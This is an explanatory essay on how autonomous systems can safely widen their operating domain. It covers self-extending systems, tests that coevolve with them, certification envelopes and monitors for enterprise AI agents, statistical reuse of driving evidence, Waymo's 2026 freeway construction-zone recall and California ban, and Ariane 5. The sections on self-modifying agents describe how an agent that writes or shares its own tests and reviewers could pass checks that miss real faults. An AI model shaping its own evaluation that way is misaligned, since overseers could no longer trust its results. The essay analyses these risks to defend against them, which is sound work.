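A system can also estimate its own reliability. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They first identify hazards, such as hitting a pedestrian, and the conditions that contribute to them. They then combine these conditions with uncertainty about the model and its data in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another. As the car drives, it enters the current light, rain and fog into the network, which estimates how likely the car's detector is to be right and how uncertain that estimate is.

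They also refine the edges of the ODD with rules learned from simulated drives, and some of the published rules are strange. Under certain conditions of light and visibility, speeds above about 44 km/h are outside the ODD, but speeds above about 57 km/h are inside it again if there is not too much rain. In heavier rain, those higher speeds are inside the ODD only when visibility is below 2.6 km. An engineer would be unlikely to write these rules, which probably reflect chance patterns in the simulations. An engineer who reviews them can reject them, but a car that adopted them automatically would treat the higher speeds as part of its domain.

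### A system that widens its own domain

Weyns and Andersson take this view furthest. They distinguish between adapting within a domain and extending it. Their wireless sensor network already adapts within its domain. It sends at minimum power when interference is low and demand is modest, so its batteries last five to eight years. In harder conditions it switches to medium or maximum power, and at maximum the batteries last one to three years. The designers planned for all three settings, so switching between them doesn't change the domain. If the network has to deliver more packets than any setting allows, it needs a new ability, which today a human team would have to add.

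Weyns and Andersson expect this work to become unmanageable for people as systems grow more complex. They propose that the system extend itself in the following way.

1. The system detects the need. Either a person gives it a new goal, or its own monitoring reports a condition it was not designed for. If that condition takes it outside its ODD, it first goes to a safe state.
2. It sets the region to be added as its target. For the network, this is the range up to 40 packets a second described earlier.
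3. It searches an online "computing warehouse" for components that could help. Each has a data sheet stating what it can do and under what conditions. One radio module, for example, offers up to 50 packets a second out to −30 dB.
4. It tries different configurations in a sandbox, a test environment separated from the running system, until one meets the target and there is enough evidence that it will work as intended.
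5. It installs that configuration and continues with the larger ODD.

Human experts may set goals, comment on what the system has found or help with the installation. Weyns and Andersson call the architecture exploratory and partly speculative, and the warehouse does not exist. They list several other unsolved problems, such as how a system should represent the parts of its ODD on which it has little information. They recommend starting in a closed environment.

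Even if all this worked, a safety engineer would worry about where the system gets its target. A person who requests an extension sets the target, but when the system detects the need itself, it takes the target from the data sheet of the component it has found. The supplier's description then determines both what the system tries to achieve and whether it has succeeded, so the test will omit any condition the supplier left out.

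The other problem is that the target covers only the added region. A self-extending system would also have to repeat some old tests and test each new extension in combination with earlier ones. The shuttle's developers failed to test such combinations.

### Tests that change with the system

Tests written for the first version of a system will provide little information about a version that has since changed itself many times. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) therefore propose in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* that the tests evolve alongside the system, a process they call scenario coevolution and define in four steps.

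- A scenario is a record c = (X, Y, g, f). X is the situation, Y is what the system did, g is true if it met its goal, and f is a score for how well it did.
- Scenario c₂ is at least as hard as c₁ if f₂ ≥ f₁ and, whenever g₁ is true, g₂ is true as well.
- A suite C′ is at least as hard as C if every scenario in C has a counterpart in C′ that is at least as hard.
- A scenario sequence is a series of suites, one for each version of the system, in which each suite is at least as hard as the one before.

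For example, if the shuttle stops 4.8 m short of a pedestrian on a wet road by day, the developers can record this as a scenario and use it as the standard for the next version. They can do the same when the system does something well that it wasn't required to do, so that later versions keep the ability.

The definitions omit any comparison of the situations. Suppose the old suite contains a wet road with a score of 0.7 and a dark street with a score of 0.8. A new suite containing only an empty, sunny street with a score of 0.95 would count as "at least as hard" under the definition. Gabor and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they also say that valid old scenarios should stay in use. Anyone automating the process should make that a formal condition, for instance by requiring each counterpart to cover the same situation.

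Their main worry is that the system and its tests may adapt to each other, since any limited suite can reward habits that work only in that suite. Part of their remedy is to have the system compete with the search for tests, so that once the system has learned to handle the hard cases, the search has to find harder ones.

But a system can also adapt too closely to the particular tests it faces during development. Gabor and colleagues therefore want the final tests to share as little data as possible with the earlier ones, though they admit that independent data are usually scarce. They also propose an "adaptation cooldown", in which the system may change a great deal in the laboratory, less at the customer's site and less still during operation. If it seems to need a drastic change after that, a person should normally review the change first.

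*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) offers some evidence for making tests harder as a system improves. In this work, AI agents rewrite themselves to get better at proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and their practice problems get harder as they improve. After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1 per cent of a fixed set of held-out problems, up from 12.7 per cent at the start. It also beat agents that had practised on unchanging problems. However, the researchers tested nine agents that had practised on changing problems and only two that had practised on unchanging ones, so the first group had more chances to produce a high score.

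### Operational envelopes for language-model agents

A language-model agent that works in an office has no road or weather, but it still needs a domain. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define its "operational envelope" as a tuple:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Π is the set of actions the agent may take, Σ the subjects it may deal with, Φ the safety properties that must always hold, Γ the regulations that apply and Λ its level of autonomy. For example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction or file a report but may not approve a loan. It must never tell customers that it has reported them.

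The levels of autonomy run from L0 to L3. At L0 the agent only makes suggestions, and at L1 it drafts plans for a person to approve. At L2 it acts within set limits and asks for help when unsure. At L3 it acts alone and reports afterwards. Moving an agent from L1 to L2 is therefore a step in the sense used here, even if its tasks and customers stay the same.

Tuan and Sanyal require each higher level to come with more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. If S(Λ) is the set of scenarios for a level and θ(Λ) is the pass mark, then

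Λⱼ > Λᵢ ⟹ |S(Λⱼ)| > |S(Λᵢ)| and θ(Λⱼ) > θ(Λᵢ)

They call this a design requirement and "not a theorem". The definition of the envelope does not imply it, and the requirement does not specify how many more scenarios a level needs, so one extra scenario and a slightly higher pass mark would satisfy it. The requirement is still sensible, because when an agent acts alone, nobody can catch its mistakes before they take effect.

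Their system approves an agent that passes at least 95 per cent of its scenarios, sends it to a human reviewer if it passes 80 to 95 per cent, and otherwise blocks it. They chose these figures as illustrations, and no agent in their pilot reached 95 per cent. An overall pass rate can also hide complete failure in a small group of scenarios, as with the shuttle's wet evenings. Requiring a perfect score would be better for a property that must always hold, such as never telling customers about reports.

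The approval is a signed certificate for one version of the agent. Any change to the agent's code, its language model or the description of its industry invalidates the certificate. After deployment, a proposed monitor would check each action against the safety properties. If an action violates one, the monitor would pause the agent, undo the action or call a person. Under these rules, an agent that rewrites its own code would lose its certificate each time, so it could extend itself only as fast as someone can test each new version.

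### Shared blind spots

The most serious objection to self-extension is that the same flaw may make a new domain unsafe and keep the system from detecting the danger. Suppose the shuttle's camera misses people in dark clothes at dusk. The shuttle makes trial runs at dusk with a safety attendant on board, then searches its records for near misses. It finds none because it never detected the people it nearly hit, so it classifies dusk as safe. More trial runs would only strengthen that mistaken conclusion.

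The same can happen with software. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Simulation tests exposed the fault before the agent went into full use. If the agent had written its own tests and put the names through the same rule, it might well have passed them.

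One mistake can spread in an agent that keeps changing itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the agent may store the result of a bad test in its memory, turn it into a skill or use it to retrain its model. A fault in the software around the model can then affect every later decision.

*Small but Mighty* (2026) evolved compact test suites to decide which rewrites a self-modifying agent may keep. Each decision took 3.5 seconds and needed no language model, so an agent could run the suite on every rewrite. The suites rejected 59.9 per cent of the rewrites that changed existing behaviour, compared with 25.3 per cent for the tests that came with the software, but still let about 40 per cent through.

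Another reply is to keep part of the evaluation where the system cannot change it. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let coding agents and the AI reviewers that grade them improve together. The reviewer stays fixed during each round, and a new one can replace it only by scoring higher on a set of cases with known answers, which neither the agents nor the reviewers can change. The program then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. On a coding benchmark, the resulting agent passed 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for a method without the learned reviewer.

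The experiment also shows why the fixed cases are needed. Of the code changes that the program accepted in that run, 83 per cent affected code that the agent and the reviewer shared. Iacob and colleagues count this as an advantage because one improvement can help both, but a mistake in the shared code can also mislead both. In a related experiment on scientific papers, reviewers were too lenient towards AI-written work, and the researchers had to correct this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting papers that an earlier reviewer had wrongly let through.

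Fixed cases protect only against the mistakes they can reveal. If they all come from the old domain, a reviewer can get every one right and still be unable to judge the new one. Someone has to add cases from the new region before the system extends itself there, and get the right answers from a source other than the system. For the shuttle at dusk, the answers could come from a thermal camera, or from having people in dark clothes stand at measured distances on a test track.

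Developers could also let the system narrow its domain by itself but require a person to approve any extension, because a wrong extension can injure someone, while a wrong restriction usually means only some lost trips. The rule has exceptions, since an unnecessary stop can be dangerous too, and it gives up much of the speed that Weyns and Andersson hoped to gain. It also works only if the approver has evidence that the system did not produce, since someone who sees only the shuttle's own records from dusk will find no near misses either.

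## Whether evidence from the old domain counts in the new one

Developers extending a domain usually have a long record from the old one, which they would like to count, while a cautious assessor would like to start again from zero. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, say that assessors currently either reuse the old evidence in full or discard it. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, is closer to discarding it, since it accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, have some sympathy with the objection that this is too strict, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is only a little less relevant than before.

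The dispute matters because safety claims about rare events need so much evidence.

### The cost of starting again

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r, testers need n to be so large that a system with a rate of r would get through without a failure only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives

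n = −ln 0.05 / r ≈ 3 / r

Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 miles takes about 3,000 miles without a failure, or about 4,700 miles if one failure occurs.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. If the driverless death rate is about the same as the human rate, measuring it to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone. More common events require far fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million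 miles, 3/r is about 4 million miles.

Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, passed 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, so a total of this size is now achievable. But the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its conditions change. A developer who restarts the count at every extension has to drive another 275 million miles each time, and few extensions would reach that total.

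### Partial credit for the old record

Strigini, Zhao, Littlewood, Salako and others have developed a method between the two extremes, called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, a complete distribution of beliefs about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When failures are very rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one. In the conservative method, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

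Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, begin with a single city. The developers aim for a death rate ε that is 100 times lower than the human rate p, and the assessor has a prior confidence θ that they have achieved it. That confidence might come from simulation, or from a simple safety monitor that engineers can verify by conventional means. In the worst case, the rest of the assessor's belief sits just above p, because failure-free driving takes longest to rule out a rate that only just breaks the limit. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is below p is

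θe^(−εn) / ( θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn) )

With θ = 0.9, this reaches 95 per cent after 69 million miles, a quarter of the distance Kalra and Paddock required. With θ = 0.1, it takes 476 million miles.

Now the company moves the same car to a second city. The assessor needs one more belief, a confidence φ that the death rate in City B is no higher than in City A. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst case then consists of three possibilities:

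| Possibility | Rate in A | Rate in B | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car meets its target in both cities | ε | ε | φ + θ − 1 |
| It breaks the limit in both | p | p | 1 − θ |
| It is almost perfect in A and breaks the limit in B | Almost 0 | p | 1 − φ |

After n_A miles in the first city and n_B in the second, all without a death, the confidence that City B is below the limit is G / (G + H + K), where

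G = (φ + θ − 1) e^(−ε(n_A + n_B))

H = (1 − θ) e^(−p(n_A + n_B))

K = (1 − φ) e^(−p·n_B)

K does not contain n_A because driving safely in City A is not evidence against the possibility that City A is an easy place. Only driving in City B can rule that out. The same formula applies when a new software version replaces the old one in the same city.

In this table, θ = 0.9 and City A has 69 million miles without a death. The confidence figures come from the formula, and the mileages come from Zhao and colleagues.

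| Confidence φ that B is no worse | Confidence in B before any driving there | Miles needed in B for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 94% | About 19 million |
| 0.8 | 74% | About 170 million |

A doubt of one per cent adds 19 million miles to the driving required. With a doubt of 20 per cent, City B needs more driving than City A did, even though the assessor now has more evidence. This is because the assessor started out 90 per cent sure that the car met its target in City A, but has only a weaker belief about City B, that it is probably no worse than City A.

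The old record can also raise confidence in City B only so far. However many miles the car drives in City A, that confidence stays below (φ + θ − 1)/θ until the car drives in City B. With θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.8, the limit is 78 per cent. With the same θ, the assessor has to be at least 95.5 per cent sure in advance that the new city is no worse to reach 95 per cent on the old record alone.

Beyond a certain point, more safe driving in City A lowers the confidence. With φ = 0.99, confidence peaks at nearly 99 per cent after several hundred million miles, but would fall to 28 per cent after 50 billion. By then the record is too good for the target rate ε to explain. The most likely remaining explanation is that City A is almost free of danger, in which case its record is no evidence about City B. No fleet has driven close to 50 billion miles, but confidence starts to fall sooner when the target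 is less demanding.

All of this assumes that nobody dies. After 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method, with θ = 0.9, requires 79 billion miles to support the claim that a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, while the RAND method requires 5 billion.

### Reasons to believe that the new domain is no worse

The method depends on φ, so the assessor has to justify a value for it. Salako and colleagues list some possible grounds. If engineers add an independent safety monitor and change nothing else, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. If they fix a known defect, the new version is probably better, but fixes sometimes introduce new defects. Confidence in a fix should therefore depend on how often fixes to similar systems have made those systems worse.

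Evidence from the old domain can also count in the new one because the old conditions were harder. Suppose type i makes up a share tᵢ of the situations a system meets, and the system fails in that type with probability qᵢ. The overall failure rate is then Σ tᵢqᵢ. If the tests contained more of the dangerous types than normal use does, and the qᵢ stay the same, the failure rate in normal use can't be higher than in the tests. The assessor could still be wrong about which types are dangerous.

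Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues work through an example of this kind, in which a car moves from winter to summer in the same city. The share of adverse situations falls from 14 to 9 per cent. They take this to support 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse, and assume 80 per cent confidence for each season that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 10,000. They aim to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000. With 200 faultless summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence in that claim is 84.4 per cent without any winter record and 89.9 per cent with 1,000 faultless winter scenarios. They calculate that those 1,000 winter scenarios add as much confidence as about 120 summer ones, and that each further winter scenario adds less.

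These confidence figures look too high for a worst case. Consider an assessor who gives a weight of 70 per cent to the car exactly meeting the 1-in-10,000 target in both seasons, and 10 per cent to each of three other possibilities:

- It meets the target in summer but always fails in winter.
- It is just over the 1-in-1,000 limit in both seasons.
- It is perfect in winter and just over the limit in summer.

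These weights satisfy every condition in the paper, but on the same evidence this assessor is 84.7 per cent confident instead of 89.9. The ratio between the two kinds of evidence is much the same, with about 160 summer scenarios counting as much as 1,000 winter ones.

It is also unclear how a drop from 14 to 9 per cent leads to 90 per cent confidence. Summer has less rain and darkness, but it may have more cyclists, and an assessor who counts only the winter hazards will miss that.

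The bigger limitation is that this reasoning only suits extensions to conditions that are probably no worse, such as moving from winter to summer. Developers often leave a condition out of the first ODD because it is harder, so when they add snow, darkness or faster roads, nobody can honestly claim that the new region is probably no worse. A weaker belief can still help a little. If an assessor were sure that the new region is at most ten times as dangerous as the old one, they could show a rate below r in the new region by showing a rate below r/10 in the old one, which would take 30/r miles there. For road deaths, that is 2.75 billion miles. For most extensions that add something harder, the evidence has to come mainly from the new region.

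### How an average hides the new region

Developers who do gather evidence in the new region can lose it again by adding it to the old. Suppose an extension accounts for 5 per cent of a fleet's driving and failures there are ten times as frequent as before. Taking the old rate as 1, the fleet's new rate is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

The fleet's failure rate has risen by only 45 per cent. If the fleet used to have 20 failures a month, it now averages 29, and at the old rate it would have 29 or more by chance in about one month in thirty. A manager might reasonably wait for another month's figures. But the new region alone has ten failures where the old rate would have produced one, which is far too many to attribute to chance.

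Comparisons with human drivers can make the problem even harder to see. A fleet that had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers before this extension would still have 74 per cent fewer afterwards, even though its crash rate in the new region would be 1.8 times the human average.

The small share also means that evidence accumulates slowly. To collect 3/r miles in a region that gets 5 per cent of the driving, the fleet has to drive 60/r miles in total. If r is the death rate for human drivers, that is 5.5 billion miles.

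### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo's experience on American freeways illustrates these problems. The company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them autonomously (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*). It was the first US company to offer the public freeway rides without a driver (eWeek, *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*). A year later, the service covered parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

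The first problems occurred at roadworks. The Washington Times (2026) gives the counts from Waymo's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. In the Phoenix area, cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. In response, Waymo's field safety committee cut back freeway driving while engineers worked on the fault (Quartz, 2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure and into lanes where construction was under way.

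Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says cars may have entered construction zones and continued at speed because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. From 16 June, Waymo updated the software to detect when a car is in such a zone and to avoid entering one. CBT News reported that the company also planned new operating procedures for freeway closures. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

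On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police drive across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a widely shared video in which an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

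On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on the state's freeways, saying that the company's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department's explanation that cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers in them, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo withdrew its freeway rides the same day in all five markets, including the three outside California, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It continued its city-street service and kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

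The restriction will last until Waymo shows that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. When the order became public on 17 November, neither the department nor the company gave a date for the return.

### How a safer driver can be an imminent hazard

Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury than comparable human drivers would have been. It puts the reduction at 95 per cent for crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93 per cent for injury crashes involving pedestrians. Sataua presents these figures alongside the DMV's finding, and the two seem at first to conflict.

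A car that drives through a closed lane at speed and hits nobody adds nothing to the crash count, however close it came to a worker. Waymo says that the November encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, but three such entries are weak evidence that an entry is safe. The approximation 3/r is too rough for three events, so we use the exact formula, (1 − r)³ = 0.05, which gives r = 0.63. At 95 per cent confidence, three entries without a collision are compatible with a collision in as many as 63 per cent of entries.

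The crash figures also average over all of the fleet's driving. Freeway service was open in only five of Waymo's markets, and even there many trips use only city streets. Waymo's totals up to June include about half a year of public freeway service but not what happened in November. As in the averaging example, a serious problem in a small part of the driving would barely change the figures.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that comparing a system with human drivers supports conclusions only about the domain in which the two are matched. Dividing crashes by miles is better than counting crashes, but the miles must also match in geography, road type and operating conditions. They add that Waymo's ownership of the cars gives it the best data for such comparisons and also makes independent replication important.

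Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the current system may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. This is the same problem as with City A and City B. Many versions of the software drove the 270 million miles, so the total supports a claim about the latest version only to the extent that we trust each version to be no worse than the last.

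The comparisons could therefore be accurate about Waymo's driving overall while the DMV is right about freeway construction zones. The DMV didn't need crash statistics for its finding, because cars kept driving into places where people were working on foot, even after the company's correction.

### What the freeway case says about carried-over competence

Waymo's cars had met roadworks on city streets, and they had driven on open freeways for years. A closed freeway lane combines the two, much as the shuttle's wet evening combined two conditions that it had passed separately. Waymo's diagnosis has two parts, and either could be a failure to carry over competence from the old domain. A car may recognise roadworks on a street but miss them on a freeway, where the signs, speeds and distances are different. Or it may recognise them but give too much weight to another hazard, such as fast traffic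 nearby. In the second case, the car still has the old skill but misjudges which hazard matters more in the new conditions, and a test of cone detection alone would not find the fault.

The faults carried over from one city to another. The same kind of mistake appeared in Phoenix in April and in the Bay Area in May, and Waymo closed its freeway service in Miami and Austin because of what had happened in California. When one driving system serves every city, its faults are likely to spread as widely as its improvements. Companies mention this drawback of generality less often than the benefits.

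For the same reason, entries into closed lanes come in groups, which makes them awkward to count.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries into freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix area | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix area | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | 3 |

The 16 entries here fall on only four dates. The formulas above assume that each test is independent, but seven cars with the same software approaching the same cones are closer to one test than to seven. This applies to successes too, so if a hundred cars pass one closure correctly, the developers shouldn't count a hundred successes.

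Waymo calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV calls the entries recurring. Both descriptions fit the table, because nobody outside the company knows how many closures its cars met. Sixteen entries would be a rate of 3.2 per cent in 500 encounters, but 0.003 per cent in 500,000. The case shows that Waymo's correction was incomplete, so an assessor who follows Salako and colleagues should now have less confidence in Waymo's next correction than in its last.

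The case counts against the assumption that a fleet with an excellent record on streets needs only a little evidence before it carries passengers on a new type of road. It doesn't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people on freeways in general, or even at closures, since human drivers enter closed lanes too. It also doesn't refute the weaker view that most driving skill carries over, which still calls for new evidence where conditions differ as much as they do between a street and a freeway.

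The missing figures are mostly in Waymo's logs. The most useful would be the share of freeway closures that its cars handled correctly, for each version of the software, with each closure counted once. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 separate closures with no entries, or about 4,700 with one entry. Closed courses and simulation could supply many of these, if the simulated closures are as varied as real ones. For each entry, investigators would also need the car's speed and its distance from the nearest worker. The rate at which human drivers enter the same closures would show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse.

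Whether competence carries over is a separate question, and Waymo's return to freeways is a chance to test it. Suppose Waymo corrects the fault using only data from Phoenix and the Bay Area. The correction has carried over if cars in Miami and Austin then handle closures as well as cars in the first two places, but not if each market needs its own correction.

The logs have to record the type of each failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that failure counts that aren't broken down by type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. For closures, a log should separate cars that drove into a closed lane from cars that avoided an open one. A correction that made the cars avoid more lanes could reduce the first error and increase the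 second, so the total might hardly change.

The logs also do not show what a car would have done if a specialist had not braked before a closure. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts can reconstruct this by replaying the recorded situation in simulation without the intervention. The result depends on the simulator, but leaving those moments out would remove the cases in which the specialist was most worried.

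## Whether callers must be checked again when the service changes

A service can pass every test in its new conditions and still cause problems for its callers, which are the software, AI agents and people that rely on it. Checking every caller after each change would be safest, but a popular service can have thousands, and its developers may not know who most of them are. Software engineers decide which callers they don't need to recheck using a rule that depends on a contract between the service and its callers.

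### The rule for replacing a service

A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where A is the set of inputs and conditions the service assumes and G is what it guarantees under them. In *Pacti* (2023), a component implements the contract if it delivers G in any environment that satisfies A.

A new contract C′ = (A′, G′) refines the old one if

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G

A larger A′ means the service copes with more conditions, and a smaller G′ means it permits fewer kinds of behaviour, which is a stricter promise. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) describes such a contract as one that "assumes less and guarantees more". A service that meets the new contract can replace the old service without any change to existing callers.

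A contract promises nothing about conditions outside its assumptions, A. Before comparing two contracts, engineers therefore extend each one's guarantee, G, to permit any behaviour outside its A. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) calls the result the saturated form.

Suppose a company's payment program calls a service that reads invoices. The service assumes that the invoices are printed in English and guarantees the right total on at least 99 per cent of them. It rejects any other input with an error message. The developers then extend the service to French invoices.

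The extension meets the rule if they leave the English part unchanged, send French invoices to a new component and reach 99 per cent there too. A caller that sends only English invoices gets the same answers as before and needs no new test, as long as the service sorts the two languages correctly.

More often, the developers retrain one model on both languages. The retrained model may still be right on 99 per cent of English invoices but fail on different ones than before. The provider has then kept its promise, but if the new errors all concern one supplier's layout, a caller that deals mainly with that supplier is much worse off.

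The guarantee may also be weaker in the new region. If the service is right on 95 per cent of French invoices and these make up a fifth of the total, its overall accuracy is 98.2 per cent, which is below the old guarantee. The provider can publish a separate figure for French. Callers that send only English invoices can then still rely on the old guarantee, but any caller that starts sending French ones has to decide whether 95 per cent is enough.

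The last problem, which is easier to miss, is that a caller may rely on a refusal that nobody wrote into the contract. Suppose the payment program used to pass every rejected invoice to a clerk, who also checked the foreign tax. After the extension, the service no longer rejects French invoices, so the program pays them without the tax check. The provider has kept to the rule, because the saturated contract permitted any behaviour on French invoices, including reading them correctly. If the provider had listed the refusal among its guarantees, the extension would have broken the rule and the provider would have known to warn its callers.

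### Ariane 5: an unchanged service with a new caller

An unchanged service can also fail when it is used in a new way. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a navigation unit whose design and software were practically the same as on Ariane 4.

The unit measured the rocket's movements and sent the measurements to the main computer, which steered the engine nozzles. Part of the unit's software aligned it before launch, and on Ariane 4 this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. That let the launch team restart the countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used the feature this way once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project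 kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

The failure went as follows.

1. Ariane 5 accelerated harder and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast as Ariane 4's.
2. About 37 seconds into the sequence, a value that depended on this velocity became too large for the 16-bit integer into which the software was converting it. Such an integer can't exceed 32,767.
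3. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The active unit ran the same software and shut down a fraction of a second later.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, and the aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

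In contract terms, the unit had a precondition that horizontal velocity stay below a limit, and the new rocket violated it. The engineers had found seven variables that might overflow but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed that the other three, including horizontal velocity, were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4's trajectory.

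Nobody passed this assumption on in a usable form. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit against it. The full-system tests could have exposed the problem, but they used a simulated unit. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board warned against assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit, and said a declaration of limitations should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

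The main computer's mistake suggests that a contract should also cover what a service sends when it fails, and that the caller must be able to tell this apart from normal data.

Like the navigation unit, the shuttle's detector had not changed when wet roads lengthened the distance the shuttle's motion planner needed. In both cases, a check that went ahead only if the service had changed would have ended there. Developers should also ask whether each caller still satisfies A and whether G is still enough for that caller.

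### Backward compatibility for learned models

The guarantee of a learned model is usually an average, such as 99 per cent accuracy, and an update can raise the average while moving the errors to new places. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a score that captures this. For an old model h₁ and a new model h₂, the score is

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that h₁ gets right)

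Suppose an update raises accuracy on 1,000 cases from 90 to 93 per cent by fixing 60 errors and introducing 30.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The new model is right on 870 of the 900 cases that the old model got right, so compatibility is 96.7 per cent. This is higher than the new model's overall accuracy of about 93 per cent, which is what compatibility would be if the two models' errors were independent. But a caller that relied on the other 30 cases now gets wrong answers for them.

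Bansal and colleagues illustrate the danger with a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98 per cent but makes new errors on elderly patients, and she no longer checks its predictions for them.

They tested the idea in an online game. Paid participants sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. Working out the answer themselves earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so always accepting its answer also earned nothing on average. Participants could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

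Halfway through the experiment, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. Participants did better than with the old version when the update introduced no new errors, but when it moved the errors to other objects, they did worse than if Marvin had never been updated.

The loss came from misplaced trust. Someone who accepted every answer after the update would have earned a cent per object on average, more than before. The participants' scores also stabilized again as they learned the new pattern, so they might have earned more with the better model if the game had lasted much longer than 75 further objects. A doctor who sees few patients of each kind would learn more slowly than a player who gets feedback after every object.

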